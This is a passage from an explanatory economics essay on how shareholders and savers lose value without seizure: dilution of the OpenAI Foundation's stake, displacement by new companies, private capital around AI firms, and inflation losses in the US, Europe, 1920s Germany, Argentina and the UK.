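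OpenAI reportedly raised more money in November. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of a first instalment, and Interfax-Ukraine, citing CNBC, puts the round at $15 billion. The Rio Times, in *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026), found no written statement from the company about the first instalment. Using the larger amount, and assuming again that the Foundation bought nothing, its position would have changed like this:

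| Date | Company valuation | Foundation's percentage | Value of its stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about $500 billion | 26% (stated) | $130 billion (stated) |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | 22.3% (estimate) | $190 billion (estimate) |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion (reported) | 22.0% (estimate) | $275 billion (estimate) |

The percentages for 2026 are estimates because OpenAI's page gives only the stake at the October 2025 closing. The company filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, but the filing was confidential (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). Shares issued to staff or used to buy other companies would make the true percentages lower.

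*The New York Times* reported in December 2026 that the Foundation's tax filing showed $167 billion in assets, including its stake in OpenAI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026). That is well above the original $130 billion but below both estimates for 2026, most likely because tax filings usually describe an earlier financial year. Most of this wealth is on paper, and the Foundation would have to sell shares or borrow against them before it could give the money away as grants.

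The Foundation has special rights to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and to replace them at any time, and its safety and security committee oversees the company's safety practices. The funding rounds could therefore reduce its share of the profits without reducing its control. An ordinary shareholder whose stake fell from 26% to 22% would have no such protection.

It is less clear how independently the Foundation can use its power. Under the 2025 arrangement, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, and a second was due to leave the company's board within a year. The people who could dismiss the company's directors were therefore mostly those same directors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* quotes Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of critics, asking whether it was a true foundation or "just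 a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Altman is OpenAI's chief executive.

That overlap matters most for the 2025 recapitalisation. Under the old structure, OpenAI limited how much its investors could earn and promised the nonprofit any profits above the limit. The Foundation gave up that claim for ordinary shares and a warrant, which will bring it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI says that the Foundation's board took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously, and that the company spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But *Our structure* gives no estimate of what the surrendered claim was worth. It could have been worth far more than the Foundation's 26% stake if OpenAI eventually makes enormous profits, but far less if it does not.

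## How new companies shrink the share held by owners of existing ones

Shareholders' portion of an economy's profits can also shrink when no insider takes anything and no company issues shares below their value. Profits grow partly through new companies, which existing shareholders do not automatically own. Displacement is the shift of profits from existing companies to new ones that their shareholders do not own.

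Suppose all the companies in a country are worth 100 billion, and a pension fund owns 1% of each, so its holdings are worth 1 billion. A founder starts a company that soon becomes worth 8 billion. Some of its customers come from older companies, whose combined value falls to 97 billion. All companies together are now worth 105 billion, so the country has gained, but the fund's holdings have fallen to 970 million, or about 0.92% of the total.

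If the newcomer had taken no customers from older companies, the fund would still have its 1 billion, but its share would have fallen almost as far, to 0.93%. An owner therefore can't tell from a falling share whether a newcomer has taken profits from those companies or simply added to the economy.

### Why an owner of the whole market must keep buying

Many savers try to own a little of every company through an index fund, which holds the companies on a published list, usually in proportion to their value. This protects them from betting on the wrong company, but they have no stake in a new company until the fund buys its shares.

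In the example, 1% of the newcomer costs 80 million. The pension fund can ask its members to pay in that much. Otherwise it has to sell about 74 million worth of its older shares to buy the newcomer's, and it ends up with 0.92% of every company. Buying in does not restore the share the fund has lost, but if the newcomer takes more business from the older companies, the fund will recover part of that further loss through its new shares.

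Index funds made this kind of trade on a large scale in 2026. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, was due to join the Nasdaq-100 index in December, soon after going public. J.P. Morgan estimated that funds tracking the index would need to buy about $12.7 billion of its shares, according to CNA's *Anthropic seen joining Nasdaq 100 in annual reshuffle, J.P. Morgan says*. Unless savers put in new money, the funds would have to sell other shares to pay for them.

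An index's publisher keeps the level from jumping when a new company joins. It calculates the level by dividing the companies' total value by a number called the divisor, and it raises the divisor when a newcomer increases the total. In the example, the newcomer raises the total from 97 billion to 105 billion, so the publisher raises the divisor by about 8%. The index level therefore tracks what investors earned on shares they already held, while the market's total value also includes companies they have yet to pay for.

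### The two percent dilution

Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, found that American profits per share had grown more slowly than the economy, even though total corporate profits had stayed at around 8–10% of GDP since 1929. New companies and new share issues had divided the total among more shares. The two investment managers were writing after the boom of the 1990s, when many investors expected profits per share to grow faster than the economy.

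For their first method, Bernstein and Arnott compared dividends per share with GDP in 16 countries from 1900 to 2000. They separated countries that had suffered heavy war damage from those that had not. These are yearly averages after inflation:

| Countries | Growth of dividends per share | Growth of GDP | Gap | Growth of GDP per person | Return with dividends reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
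| United States | 0.6% | 3.3% | 2.7 points | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Seven with little war damage, including the US | 0.7% | 3.0% | 2.3 points | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| Nine with heavy war damage | −1.4% | 2.7% | 4.1 points | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| All 16 | −0.5% | 2.8% | 3.3 points | 1.9% | 5.1% |

Dividends grew more slowly than the economy by 0.2 percentage points a year in Sweden and 7.5 points in Japan. Bernstein and Arnott attribute the wider gap in war-damaged countries to rebuilding, which required so much new capital that the old shareholders ended up with a small part of the recovered economy. Rebuilding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since some of these shareholders also suffered from political upheaval and confiscation.

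The second method needs only American stock market data, which they took from the end of 1925 to June 2002. If the total value of the market rises tenfold while share prices rise fivefold, the number of shares must have doubled. In general:

net dilution = (1 + growth in total market value) / (1 + growth in share prices) − 1

By the end of 2001, total value had grown 5.49 times as much as prices, a gap of 2.3% a year, the same as in the seven countries with little war damage. Bernstein and Arnott adjusted for two months in which the database added whole stock exchanges, because the companies on those exchanges were not new.

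The close match may be partly a coincidence, because the two methods measure different things. Dividends per share also fall behind when companies decide to pay out less of their profit. Total market value rises when an old family business lists its shares, even though the economy has gained no new company. It also rises when an existing company sells new shares at a fair price, which costs its owners nothing.

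Population growth also accounts for much of the gap. American GDP per person grew by 2.0% a year, so dividends per share fell behind output per person by 1.4 points a year, compared with 2.7 points for total output. Owners have therefore lost much less ground relative to the average person than relative to the whole economy.

Rising share prices can hide dilution for a long time. After inflation, American share prices grew only about one percentage point a year more slowly than GDP between 1871 and the early 2000s. Bernstein and Arnott estimate that the gap would have been about two points if investors had not started paying far more for each dollar of profit.

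A gap of 2% a year halves an owner's share in about 35 years (1 / 1.02^35 = 0.50). At 2.3%, it takes about 30 years. Few people would notice the change from one year to the next, but someone who inherits stocks at 30 could see their share of the economy halve by retirement.

### Spent dividends, buybacks and growing wealth

That calculation assumes the owner spends every dividend. Suppose the economy grows by 3% a year and dividends per share by 1%, both after inflation, and share prices rise in line with dividends. After 35 years, a holding of 100,000 is worth about 142,000 in today's money and has paid the owner an income throughout. But the economy is 2.8 times its original size, so the owner's share of it has halved.

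Owners who reinvested their dividends did much better. Their return was higher than economic growth in 14 of the 16 countries, equal to it in Japan and slightly lower in Italy. Before taxes and fees, an American owner could have spent a little over 3% of the holding each year and still kept pace with GDP. Shareholders as a group could hardly have outgrown the economy forever, so some of those who kept their share must have bought stock from others who were selling to spend the money.

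The two percent dilution is therefore closer to the amount an owner had to reinvest each year to keep the same share, and is a poor measure of how much money shareholders lost. Reinvesting that much is easy for a wealthy family with a large income from other sources, but much harder for a pensioner who lives on dividends.

Companies can also reduce their share count by buying back their own shares. The effect should be measured by subtracting newly issued shares from buybacks. Bernstein and Arnott found that buybacks modestly exceeded new issues in the United States in the late 1980s, and even the ten-year average rate of dilution briefly fell below zero. In the late 1990s, when investors talked most enthusiastically about buybacks, companies were issuing new shares at a pace that only the boom of 1926–1930 had exceeded.

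Those figures end in 2002, so they don't show the effect of later buybacks. In any case, a buyback resembles a dividend because the company pays cash to the shareholders who sell. An index fund that sells a proportional part of its holding can use the cash to buy shares in new companies, but if the fund's investors spend it instead, their share of the economy falls, as it would if they spent a dividend.

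Some people doubt that the share matters. The blogger Zvi writes in *Dos Capital* that he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a much longer life, even if other people owned galaxies. He is probably right that the amount a person has matters more than the share for food, medicine and most other goods. He also concedes that very large fortunes can turn into political power, and a growing economy cannot give everyone more of that.

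### Who receives new ideas

Bernstein and Arnott's measurements do not explain why shareholders could not own part of the new companies from the start. In the model in *Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015), a few lucky people receive valuable new companies in each period, while almost everyone else receives nothing. Nobody can sell a claim on a company that they might found in the future. A student, for example, cannot sell investors 1% of every business she will start in the next 40 years. She may never start one, and investors could hardly force her to.

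The model has a simple link between the growth of all companies and the growth of existing ones:

growth of existing companies' dividends = (1 + growth of all dividends) × (1 − newcomers' fraction of the total) − 1

In the pension fund example, if dividends move in line with company values, total dividends grow by 5% and the newcomer pays 7.6% of them. Existing companies' dividends fall by 3% (1.05 × 0.924 − 1). If the newcomer paid only 3% of the total, existing companies' dividends would grow by almost 2%. Existing companies can keep growing under displacement as long as newcomers account for less than all of the growth in the total.

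In the model, the divisor of a stock index rises in step with the newcomers' fraction. Gârleanu and colleagues therefore estimated displacement by comparing total dividends with dividends per share of an index. For the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, they found a difference of about 2% a year in data from roughly 1960 to 2010, and traced most of it to companies joining the index. They also distinguished falls in dividends per share that came with changes in the index from falls that came from ordinary bad years.

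The risk of displacement appears to affect share prices. Shares have historically earned more than safe bonds, a difference known as the equity premium. Gârleanu and colleagues estimate that about a third of this premium in 1966–2012 compensated investors for the risk that newcomers would take their companies' profits. Shares in companies that tended to do well when newcomers gained ground returned about 3.5 percentage points a year less than shares in those that did worst, presumably because investors valued them as a kind of insurance. The researchers caution that some of these estimates are imprecise.

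If this is right, shareholders already receive some payment for the displacement they expect. Someone who buys a share at a price that allows for future competitors loses to them only if they arrive faster or take more than buyers had expected.

Founders do not sell their whole company to the public. Gârleanu and Panageas (2025), in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, assume that founders would like to sell because most new ideas turn out to be worth very little, and selling would protect them from that risk. But a founder who had sold the whole company would have little reason to run it well, so buyers want the founder to keep a large stake. Private-equity funds buy part of the rest for their investors. Each fund can invest in only some of the new companies and may miss the few that become enormous.

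In the model in *Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018), shareholders of existing companies also lose part of the profit from new ideas to the innovators those companies employ, because the companies need them to produce the ideas. In the same model, technical progress that makes workers more productive with any equipment also helps the owners of old factories, whereas progress built into new machines makes the old ones less valuable.

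Kogan and colleagues used patents to look for this effect. They estimated each patent's value from how much the company's share price rose when it received the patent. In periods when new patents were worth more, the stock market as a whole returned less, and inequality of income, wealth and consumption rose. The method misses unpatented ideas and private companies' patents, which are probably an important source of displacement.

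Today's shareholders cannot buy a stake in the ideas of founders who have not yet been born, so even a perfect market among people alive today would leave some of the risk from new companies. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012), in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, emphasise that different generations cannot insure each other.

### Displacement and the three-question test

Most displacement of older companies by new ones does not meet the test for expropriation without seizure. A new company's founders and backers gain because they own a company that made something customers preferred, not because they set the terms on which other people hold shares in older companies. Those shareholders may also be customers of the new company and benefit from its better or cheaper product.

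The owners could usually also sell their shares before the damage was complete and buy shares in the newcomer. Many would have picked the wrong newcomer, but a loss caused by bad luck is not expropriation.

The answer changes if the person who controls an existing company also controls the new one. Suppose a controlling shareholder moves a promising project from a listed company to a private company of his own. He gains from a decision that he made and the other shareholders could not stop. In the statistics, the other shareholders' loss would look like ordinary displacement, although it has more in common with a loss from a rigged share issue.

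When a new company stays private, shareholders in older companies can still sell their shares, but they cannot buy into the company that is taking their profits. They lose the best protection against displacement, which is to own shares in both the old and new companies.

### Returns inside private companies

The economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that this exclusion could become a major source of inequality. They expect AI and robots eventually to replace human labour so completely that nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. If the fastest-growing capital is in private companies, most people will be unable to share in its growth. They point out that the sultan of Oman can buy a direct stake in the AI company xAI, while an American cannot do so through a workplace retirement account.

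They call the trend the "privatization of returns". According to their essay, private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The figure includes closely held companies of all kinds and does not separate out how much of the increase came from fast-growing technology companies.

The usual explanation for why companies have less reason to list is that more of their value now lies in ideas and software. Outsiders find these harder to assess than factories, and a company that explains its technology to the public may help its competitors. Large investors can pay experts to examine the company in private, but small investors cannot, so they will offer less for the shares. Trammell and Patel add that companies would have even less reason to list in a very unequal world, because ordinary savers would have too little money to make listing worthwhile.

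*Private Capital Markets and Inequality* (2025) estimates that rich Americans' share of the early-stage financing it studies tripled between 2004 and 2022. The paper also compares states that were more and less exposed to a tax break on such investments, and finds that this growing participation widened the income gap between the wealthy and everyone else by 6%. This appears to be mainly because early investments earned unusually high returns.

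Ordinary savers can still invest in private companies indirectly. They can buy shares in listed companies that own parts of private ones, as Microsoft does of OpenAI. Banks also lend depositors' money to private companies, though depositors earn only interest. Trammell and Patel note that AI could reverse the trend by making ideas easier to value or by making it cheaper to pool small savings, but they doubt that poorer investors will ever earn returns as high as rich ones do.

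Founders currently hold large stakes in their companies, which limits the share that goes to people who are already wealthy and lets a person with a good idea become rich without an inheritance. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs and investors own those systems. The AI researcher Beren Millidge considers new companies owned by AI systems themselves.

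Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but owning one may not help much either. In Gârleanu and Panageas's model, real estate protects its owners from displacement because new companies need it as much as old ones do. Trammell and Patel doubt that this applies to a cheap family house, which would contribute nothing to an economy of robots and data centres. Both arguments could be right, because land that new companies want could rise in value while most houses do not.

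In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputed the essay's wider forecast but did not address private companies. He pointed out that fast progress also makes recent equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a return of 3%, each new machine has to earn about 33% a year to be worth buying. Capital can keep growing without limit, and take nearly all income, only if returns stay above that level forever.

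Albrecht's argument makes it less certain that today's AI investors will own everything later, because new companies can displace the ones they own too. In 2003, Bernstein and Arnott similarly compared rapid technical change to wartime destruction, since both force owners to replace equipment early. But obsolescence does little to help small savers who cannot buy into the next generation of companies, while large investors can absorb losses on old machines and still pay for new ones.

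Public access to AI companies has improved since the essay appeared. SpaceX, a "rocket-and-AI company" according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), listed its shares in June 2026. Anthropic followed in November, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share in the largest public offering on record. It planned to reserve up to 20% of the shares for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

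Anthropic was already worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, counting only shares already issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Most of the growth until then had therefore gone to founders, employees and private backers. Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion, so anyone whose index fund included those two companies had indirectly owned a little of Anthropic.

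Only about 6% of the company's shares could trade at first, according to a Morningstar analysis cited in Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle*. Small investors' part of the offering was therefore at most about 1% of the company. The seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes through a special share, so the new owners have a claim on future profits but cannot outvote them.

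Index funds will give many more people a stake in new companies, though not all at once. Nasdaq and FTSE Russell, which publish major stock indexes, changed their rules in 2026 to admit large new companies sooner, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes*. The S&P 500 still requires a record of profits, and Morningstar expected Anthropic to need at least a year to qualify. Savers whose retirement money tracks the S&P 500 will have to wait or buy the shares separately.

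A public listing also does little for people with nothing to invest. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public stock held by households, while the poorer half owned 1%.

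## Inflation and the holders of fixed-money claims

The poorer half of American households own so little stock that neither cheap share issues nor new companies can cost them much directly. But inflation affects anyone with a nominal claim, such as a bank deposit, a bond or a fixed pension.

### Expected and surprise inflation

Suppose a government sells a bond that will pay 100,000 in ten years, and everyone expects prices to rise by 2% a year. Buyers expect the payment to buy about what 82,000 buys today, so they pay less for the bond. If inflation is 2%, they get what they paid for. If it is 7%, the payment buys only about what 51,000 buys today. The bondholder loses the difference and the government gains the same amount, because it repays the bond in money worth much less than either side expected.

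For a fixed sum due in T years, the loss compared with what the lender expected is:

loss = 1 − e^(−xT)

Here x is the unexpected part of each year's inflation, and e is about 2.718. Five percentage points of unexpected inflation a year for ten years give 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. The formula assumes that prices rise continuously, but compounding once a year gives almost the same answer.

Surprises can also favour lenders. If inflation is two points lower than expected for ten years, the bondholder gains about 22% by the same formula, at the government's expense. A lender is taking an ordinary risk if surprises can go either way and the government does not engineer them.

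How much a saver loses also depends on how soon they can renegotiate. A depositor who notices higher inflation can look for a better rate within months, unless the state holds rates down. The owner of a long bond can sell it, but only at a lower price, because buyers have noticed the inflation too.

Doepke and Schneider use two extreme cases to put limits on the loss. In one, inflation surprises savers every year and they never adjust. In the other, they learn at the start that inflation will be five points higher for a decade, and they protect themselves as soon as each claim falls due. The formulas give these losses:

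| Claim | Surprised every year | Adjusts as soon as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit, renegotiated after six months | 39% | 2.5% |
| Payment due in five years | 39% | 22% |
| Payment due in ten years or more | 39% | 39% |

Quick adjustment helps less when inflation is very high. If inflation exceeds expectations by 25 percentage points a year, a payment due in five years loses 92% of its real value in the first case and 71% in the second.

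### Winners and losers in the United States

To find out who would bear these losses, Doepke and Schneider combined official US accounts of who owed money to whom from 1952 to 2004 with a survey of about 4,500 households that deliberately included many rich ones. They matched each claim to somebody else's debt and assigned bonds held by investment funds to the funds' owners. They also replaced the face value of bonds and loans with a market value based on the remaining payments.

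The method treats the assets of traditional pension plans, which promise a set pension, as belonging to the employer, on the grounds that the employer bears the inflation risk. But retirees whose pensions are fixed in dollars also bear some of that risk, so the method may understate what retirees lose.

The experiment added five points of unexpected inflation a year for ten years, similar to what the country went through in the 1970s. In each range below, the smaller number is for savers who adjust as soon as possible, and the larger is for savers whom inflation surprises every year. All figures are percentages of a year's GDP.

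| Group | Inflation starting after 1989 | Inflation starting after 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Government | gains 5.2–13.0% | gains 3.6–10.8% |
| Foreign lenders | lose 3.2–5.2% | lose 4.8–7.7% |
| Household groups that lose | lose 5.7–15.2% | lose 3.6–8.2% |
| Household groups that gain | gain 3.5–7.9% | gain 4.7–7.0% |

In the 1989 version, about two-thirds of household losses fell on the wealthiest tenth, and about three-quarters of household gains went to middle-class families under 45 with fixed-rate mortgages. About 84% of households headed by someone over 75 lost, and their average loss, among those that lost, was between half and one and a half years' income. Roughly three-quarters of households headed by someone 35 or younger gained.

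If inflation surprised them every year, middle-class households over 75 lost 15% of their net worth and rich ones lost 11%. If they adjusted to it as soon as possible, the middle class lost less than 3%, but the rich still lost almost 5%. The middle class kept more of its savings in deposits, while the rich owned more long-term bonds.

By the end of 2004, foreigners held more American nominal claims than American households did, and the same inflation would have cost them between 6.9% and 12.0% of US GDP. Doepke and Schneider call inflation "a powerful tool for implicitly defaulting on foreign debt". Foreign lenders have a stronger case than most Americans that they never agreed to the loss, because they cannot vote in the country whose government gains.

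The experiment changes only the value of existing claims. In an actual inflation, wages and pensions may also fall behind prices, and a government may use its gain to help the people it has hurt.

### The surge of 2021–2023

The rise in prices after the pandemic allowed economists to measure unexpected inflation. At the start of 2021, forecasters expected inflation of 0.4% to 1.7% a year in the four largest euro area countries. Over the next three years, prices rose by roughly 14% in France and Spain, 16% in Italy and 20% in Germany.

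Pallotti, Paz-Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Who Bears the Costs of Inflation?*, estimated how this affected households, including the effects of wages, pensions, energy bills and government support. They also estimated how much the four governments gained because inflation reduced the real value of their debts, then adjusted the figure for extra tax revenue and higher spending.

| Country | Average household loss, as a share of three years' income | Average household loss in euros | Government's gain on its debt, as a share of three years' GDP | Government's result after other revenue and costs |
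|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.0% | 8,000 | 3.5% | −0.6% to 0.5% |
| France | 2.5% | 2,700 | 4.8% | 1.3% to 2.1% |
| Italy | 9.0% | 6,400 | 7.5% | 4.5% to 5.1% |
| Spain | 3.5% | 2,600 | 4.5% | 1.6% to 2.2% |

A little over a quarter of all households gained, including about half of those aged 25 to 44. Some groups of German and Italian retirees lost up to 14% of three years' income. As in the American experiment, the results differed mainly because older people held deposits and younger people owed mortgages.

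Much of the average loss, however, came from wages rather than savings. Inflation cut the purchasing power of wages by about 9.5% of household income, and pay rises made up only about 3%. Workers suffered that loss whether or not they owned a nominal claim, so the household losses in the table overstate the losses on savings. But surveys capture only a third to a half of the nominal assets in the national accounts, mostly because they miss very rich households, so the largest individual losses on bonds and deposits probably do not appear at all.

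*Distributional Impacts of Inflation Accounting for Behavioral Effects and Real Assets* (Cicek, Pico Mejía and colleagues, 2026) estimates that households in 18 European countries lost an average of 18.5% of one year's income to inflation in the year to mid-2022. That is about 6% of three years' income, which is within the range for the four large countries, although it comes from a much shorter period. The poorest fifth of households lost 26.7% of a year's income, more than twice the share lost by the richest fifth. This casts doubt on the idea that inflation mainly moves wealth from the old and rich to the young and less well off.

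The treatment of homes explains some of the disagreement. When Cicek and colleagues included them, all income groups in Ireland, Slovakia and Slovenia gained, because house prices there had risen faster than inflation. Italians lost an average of 72% of a year's income, compared with the equivalent of 27% in Pallotti and colleagues' figures. A family whose house price lags behind inflation has less wealth on paper but still lives in the same house, so the 72% figure is a poor guide to how much worse off Italians felt. Cicek and colleagues also acknowledge that house prices may have moved for reasons unrelated to inflation.

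Using a model of the economy, Brzoza-Brzezina and Rigato (2026) find in *The great redistribution that wasn’t* that the shocks behind the inflation of 2021 and 2022 shifted wealth from young and poor households to older and richer ones, but that the European Central Bank largely offset this shift by leaving interest rates unchanged until mid-2022. They separate the effects of the original shocks from those of the bank's response, whereas Pallotti and colleagues measured the two together, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. It is well established that unexpected inflation reduces the real value of nominal claims and public debts, but which households end up worst off also depends on what happens to wages, house prices and interest rates.

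### Germany, 1914–1925

Germany paid for much of the First World War by selling bonds to its own citizens, raising close to 100 billion marks in nine public loans. Prices more than doubled during the war, then rose much faster as the government covered its deficits with newly created money. In November 1923 a new currency replaced the paper mark at one trillion to one. At that rate, the 100 billion marks from the war loans were worth about ten pfennigs, a tenth of one new mark.

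Private debts shrank in the same way. A farmer who had borrowed 50,000 marks before the war could have paid off the mortgage in late 1923 with money that would not buy a postage stamp. Savings accounts and life insurance policies became worthless too. Trustees for orphans and charities did especially badly, because the law had steered them into supposedly safe investments such as government bonds and mortgages. Savers who saw what was happening could do little to protect themselves by moving into other fixed-money claims, because at those rates of inflation even a payment due in a few months lost nearly all its value.

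On paper, the government gained the most, because its domestic war debt all but disappeared. Companies with debts also gained. Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper) Inflation*, used newly digitised records from 1919 to 1923 and found that bankruptcies fell sharply as inflation wiped out what companies owed. Interest costs fell further for companies that had started with more nominal debt, and their share values and employment rose relative to other companies. Some of the money savers lost had therefore kept businesses open and people in work.

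On November 28, 1923, the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court, refused to let a borrower pay off a mortgage with the same number of marks as the original debt, because those marks were now nearly worthless. Currency law treated all marks as equal, but the civil code required people to carry out contracts in good faith, and the court decided that the good-faith rule took priority. The ruling threatened to send millions of old debts to court, where judges could set a different repayment for each one.

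The government moved to limit the damage. An emergency decree in February 1924 restored 15% of the value of mortgages and several other private claims, and left its own bonds for later. After protests from creditors, parliament passed more generous laws in July 1925. For claims that dated from before the inflation, they restored roughly these shares of the original gold value:

| Claim | Share restored |
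|---|---|
| Mortgage | 25%, with repayment of the principal delayed until 1932 |
| Industrial bond | 15%, with a possible supplement for original holders |
| Savings bank deposit | at least 12.5% in most cases |
| Government bond | 2.5%, or up to about 12.5% for people who had held it since before July 1920 |
| Ordinary bank account | nothing |

The German government required farmers and homeowners to repay a quarter of their mortgages, while it repaid far less of its own debt. It had some excuse, because it owed reparations and could only have paid bondholders more by taxing a population that included many of the same ruined savers. From 1924 the German states also taxed the owners of older buildings on part of what inflation had saved them. The states spent the revenue on housing construction and general needs, so it did not go to the lenders who had borne the loss.

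By the three-question test, this was expropriation without seizure for holders of government bonds. The government gained, it had set the terms by creating the money, and bondholders could not exit without accepting the loss. The case of mortgage lenders is less clear, because most of the borrowers who gained had no control over the currency.

### Index-linked claims

The obvious protection against inflation is a claim whose payments rise with a price index. If a bond promises 100 and the index has risen by 40% since the government issued it, the holder receives 140. Pensions can also be indexed. Of the four countries that Pallotti and colleagues studied, Spain raised pensions the most to keep up with inflation. About half of its retirees were better off after the inflation surge, a far larger share than in the other three.

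But an index-linked claim is only as good as the index, and a state that owes linked debt often also controls the office that compiles it. If the published index understates inflation, the share of purchasing power that the holder keeps is:

value kept = (1 + official price rise) / (1 + true price rise)

#### Argentina's official index

In January 2007 the Argentine government intervened in INDEC, the national statistics institute, whose consumer price index set the payments on some of the bonds that Argentina had issued after its default. INDEC's own figures soon conflicted. In the first eight months of 2007, the index rose by 5%, while a separate INDEC report showed supermarket prices in Buenos Aires rising by 14.1%, according to MercoPress' *Inflationary debate rages in Argentina* (2007). Provincial statistics offices put overall inflation close to 15%. For the whole year, INDEC reported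 8.5%, while Goldman Sachs estimated between 16% and 20%, according to LatinFinance's *Argentina’s INDEC Under Fire Again*.

In *Online and official price indexes*, Cavallo (2013) independently checked Argentina's official inflation figures. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded the daily price of every product on the website of the country's largest supermarket. He combined these prices into an index, using the official weights for each type of product, and compared it with the matching parts of the official index. Annual inflation averaged 20.14% in the online index and 8.38% in the official data. Over the whole period, the online index rose by more than 100% and the official one by 35%.

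A single supermarket might have been unusual, so Cavallo used the same method in four other countries. Average inflation in Chile was 3.00% online and 3.19% in official data. In Venezuela, where prices were rising much faster, the figures were 27.43% and 29.38%. In Argentina, the gap between online and official inflation was similar at a second supermarket and among goods with government price controls. Argentina's official numbers looked a lot like the online ones divided by three. The data cover only food, drink and household products, but these made up nearly half of the official index.

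If the online index was right, a claim linked to the official one kept at most 1.35 / 2.00, or about 68%, of its purchasing power over three and a half years. Holders could sell, but buyers who distrusted the index would not pay full price. The Argentine government owed the money and had taken charge of the office that measured how much it owed, so this case meets all three parts of the test. Buyers of linked bonds therefore have reason to care who compiles the index. Cavallo and Bertolotto (2016) report in *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016* that the statistics institute stopped producing the discredited series in December 2015.

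#### The UK's Retail Prices Index

The British case is more complicated because bondholders stand to lose from an improvement to the index. Since 1981 the UK government has sold index-linked gilts, bonds whose payments follow the Retail Prices Index, or RPI. Because of flaws in its calculation, the RPI shows inflation about one percentage point a year higher than the CPIH, the consumer price index that the UK Statistics Authority prefers. In 2019 the authority decided to bring the CPIH's methods and data into the RPI, which would keep its name. The change is due in February 2030, according to Linklaters' *RPI judicial review*.

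At one point a year, a payment due 20 years after the change will be about 18% smaller than under the old method (1 − 1 / 1.01^20). Pension funds for employees of BT, Ford and Marks and Spencer, which had bought large amounts of these bonds to cover pensions that rise with prices, challenged the decision in court. The High Court's *BT Pension Scheme Trustees -v- UK Statistics Authority* (2022) records claims that the change had reduced the value of the bonds by around £90–100 billion. About 10.5 million people had private pensions that promised a set benefit, and most of those pensions followed the RPI. Their members would reportedly lose between 4% and 9% of their lifetime benefits, with women losing more on average because they live longer.

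The bonds' protections for holders had weakened over time. Gilts issued up to 2002 let holders demand early repayment if a fundamental change to the RPI harmed them. To avoid triggering that clause, Parliament gave the Chancellor, the UK's finance minister, a veto over such changes. The last of those gilts matures in 2030, after which the veto has no practical use. Gilts sold since September 2005 protect holders only if the RPI stops being published. In that case the Chancellor must choose a replacement fair to both the Treasury and the bondholders.

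The funds lost on every point. The judge held that Parliament had given the statistics authority the job of producing good statistics, which did not include weighing bondholders' interests against those of other users of the index. He also held that the RPI would still exist after 2030, even if it was calculated by entirely different methods, so the newer gilts' protection would not apply. The Chancellor had considered the effect on pensioners before refusing compensation, and the law did not require him to consult anyone about it. The judge refused permission to appeal, and the trustees decided not to ask the Court of Appeal for it, according to BT Pension Scheme's *RPI Judicial Review update* (2022).

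The holders may lose nothing by the purchasing-power baseline, because the new RPI should measure inflation more accurately than the old one. But a buyer who knew that the RPI ran a percentage point too high would have accepted a lower stated return in exchange. Removing that point takes away part of the return the buyer bargained for, even if it corrects a mistake. The funds therefore have a much better argument under the market-return baseline than under the purchasing-power one.

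The case is also weaker than Argentina's because an independent authority made the change openly and for good statistical reasons. The Chancellor even used his veto to delay it until 2030. Many people outside government will also gain, including tenants whose rents follow the RPI and some former students whose loan interest partly depends on it. Still, the state will save a great deal on its bonds, and it had stopped offering the only clause that would have let investors leave on the original terms.

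### When losers are also taxpayers, borrowers or homeowners

A person can lose from surprise inflation as a saver and gain from it in other roles. Someone with government bonds may also have a mortgage, own shares in companies with debts, and pay the taxes that service the national debt. If those gains were large enough, they would offset most of the loss on the bonds.

This is partly true, and the best measurements already allow for some of it. Doepke and Schneider's results are based on net nominal positions, which subtract these debts. The offsets brought the average for households aged 46 to 55 close to zero, but many of these households still had large losses. About 40% of them were net lenders, and winners and losers alike typically saw changes of around 40% of a year's income when inflation surprised them every year.

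Taxpayers' gains rarely go to the people who lost. Suppose ten people pay equal taxes, and one of them owns all of the government's bonds, worth 1 million. Surprise inflation removes 39% of their value, or 390,000. If the government passes on the whole gain in equal tax cuts, each person gets 39,000. The bondholder is left 351,000 worse off, and the other nine gain at that person's expense. If a foreign pension fund owned the bonds, it would get no tax cut.

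The government may also have no gain left to pass on. In Germany, energy support, higher pensions and other spending cost roughly as much as the state gained on its debt in 2021–2023. Italy's government kept a much larger gain, and Pallotti and colleagues note that transfers or tax cuts on that scale could have reduced households' losses considerably. Such compensation depends on a later political decision, which an individual bondholder cannot control.

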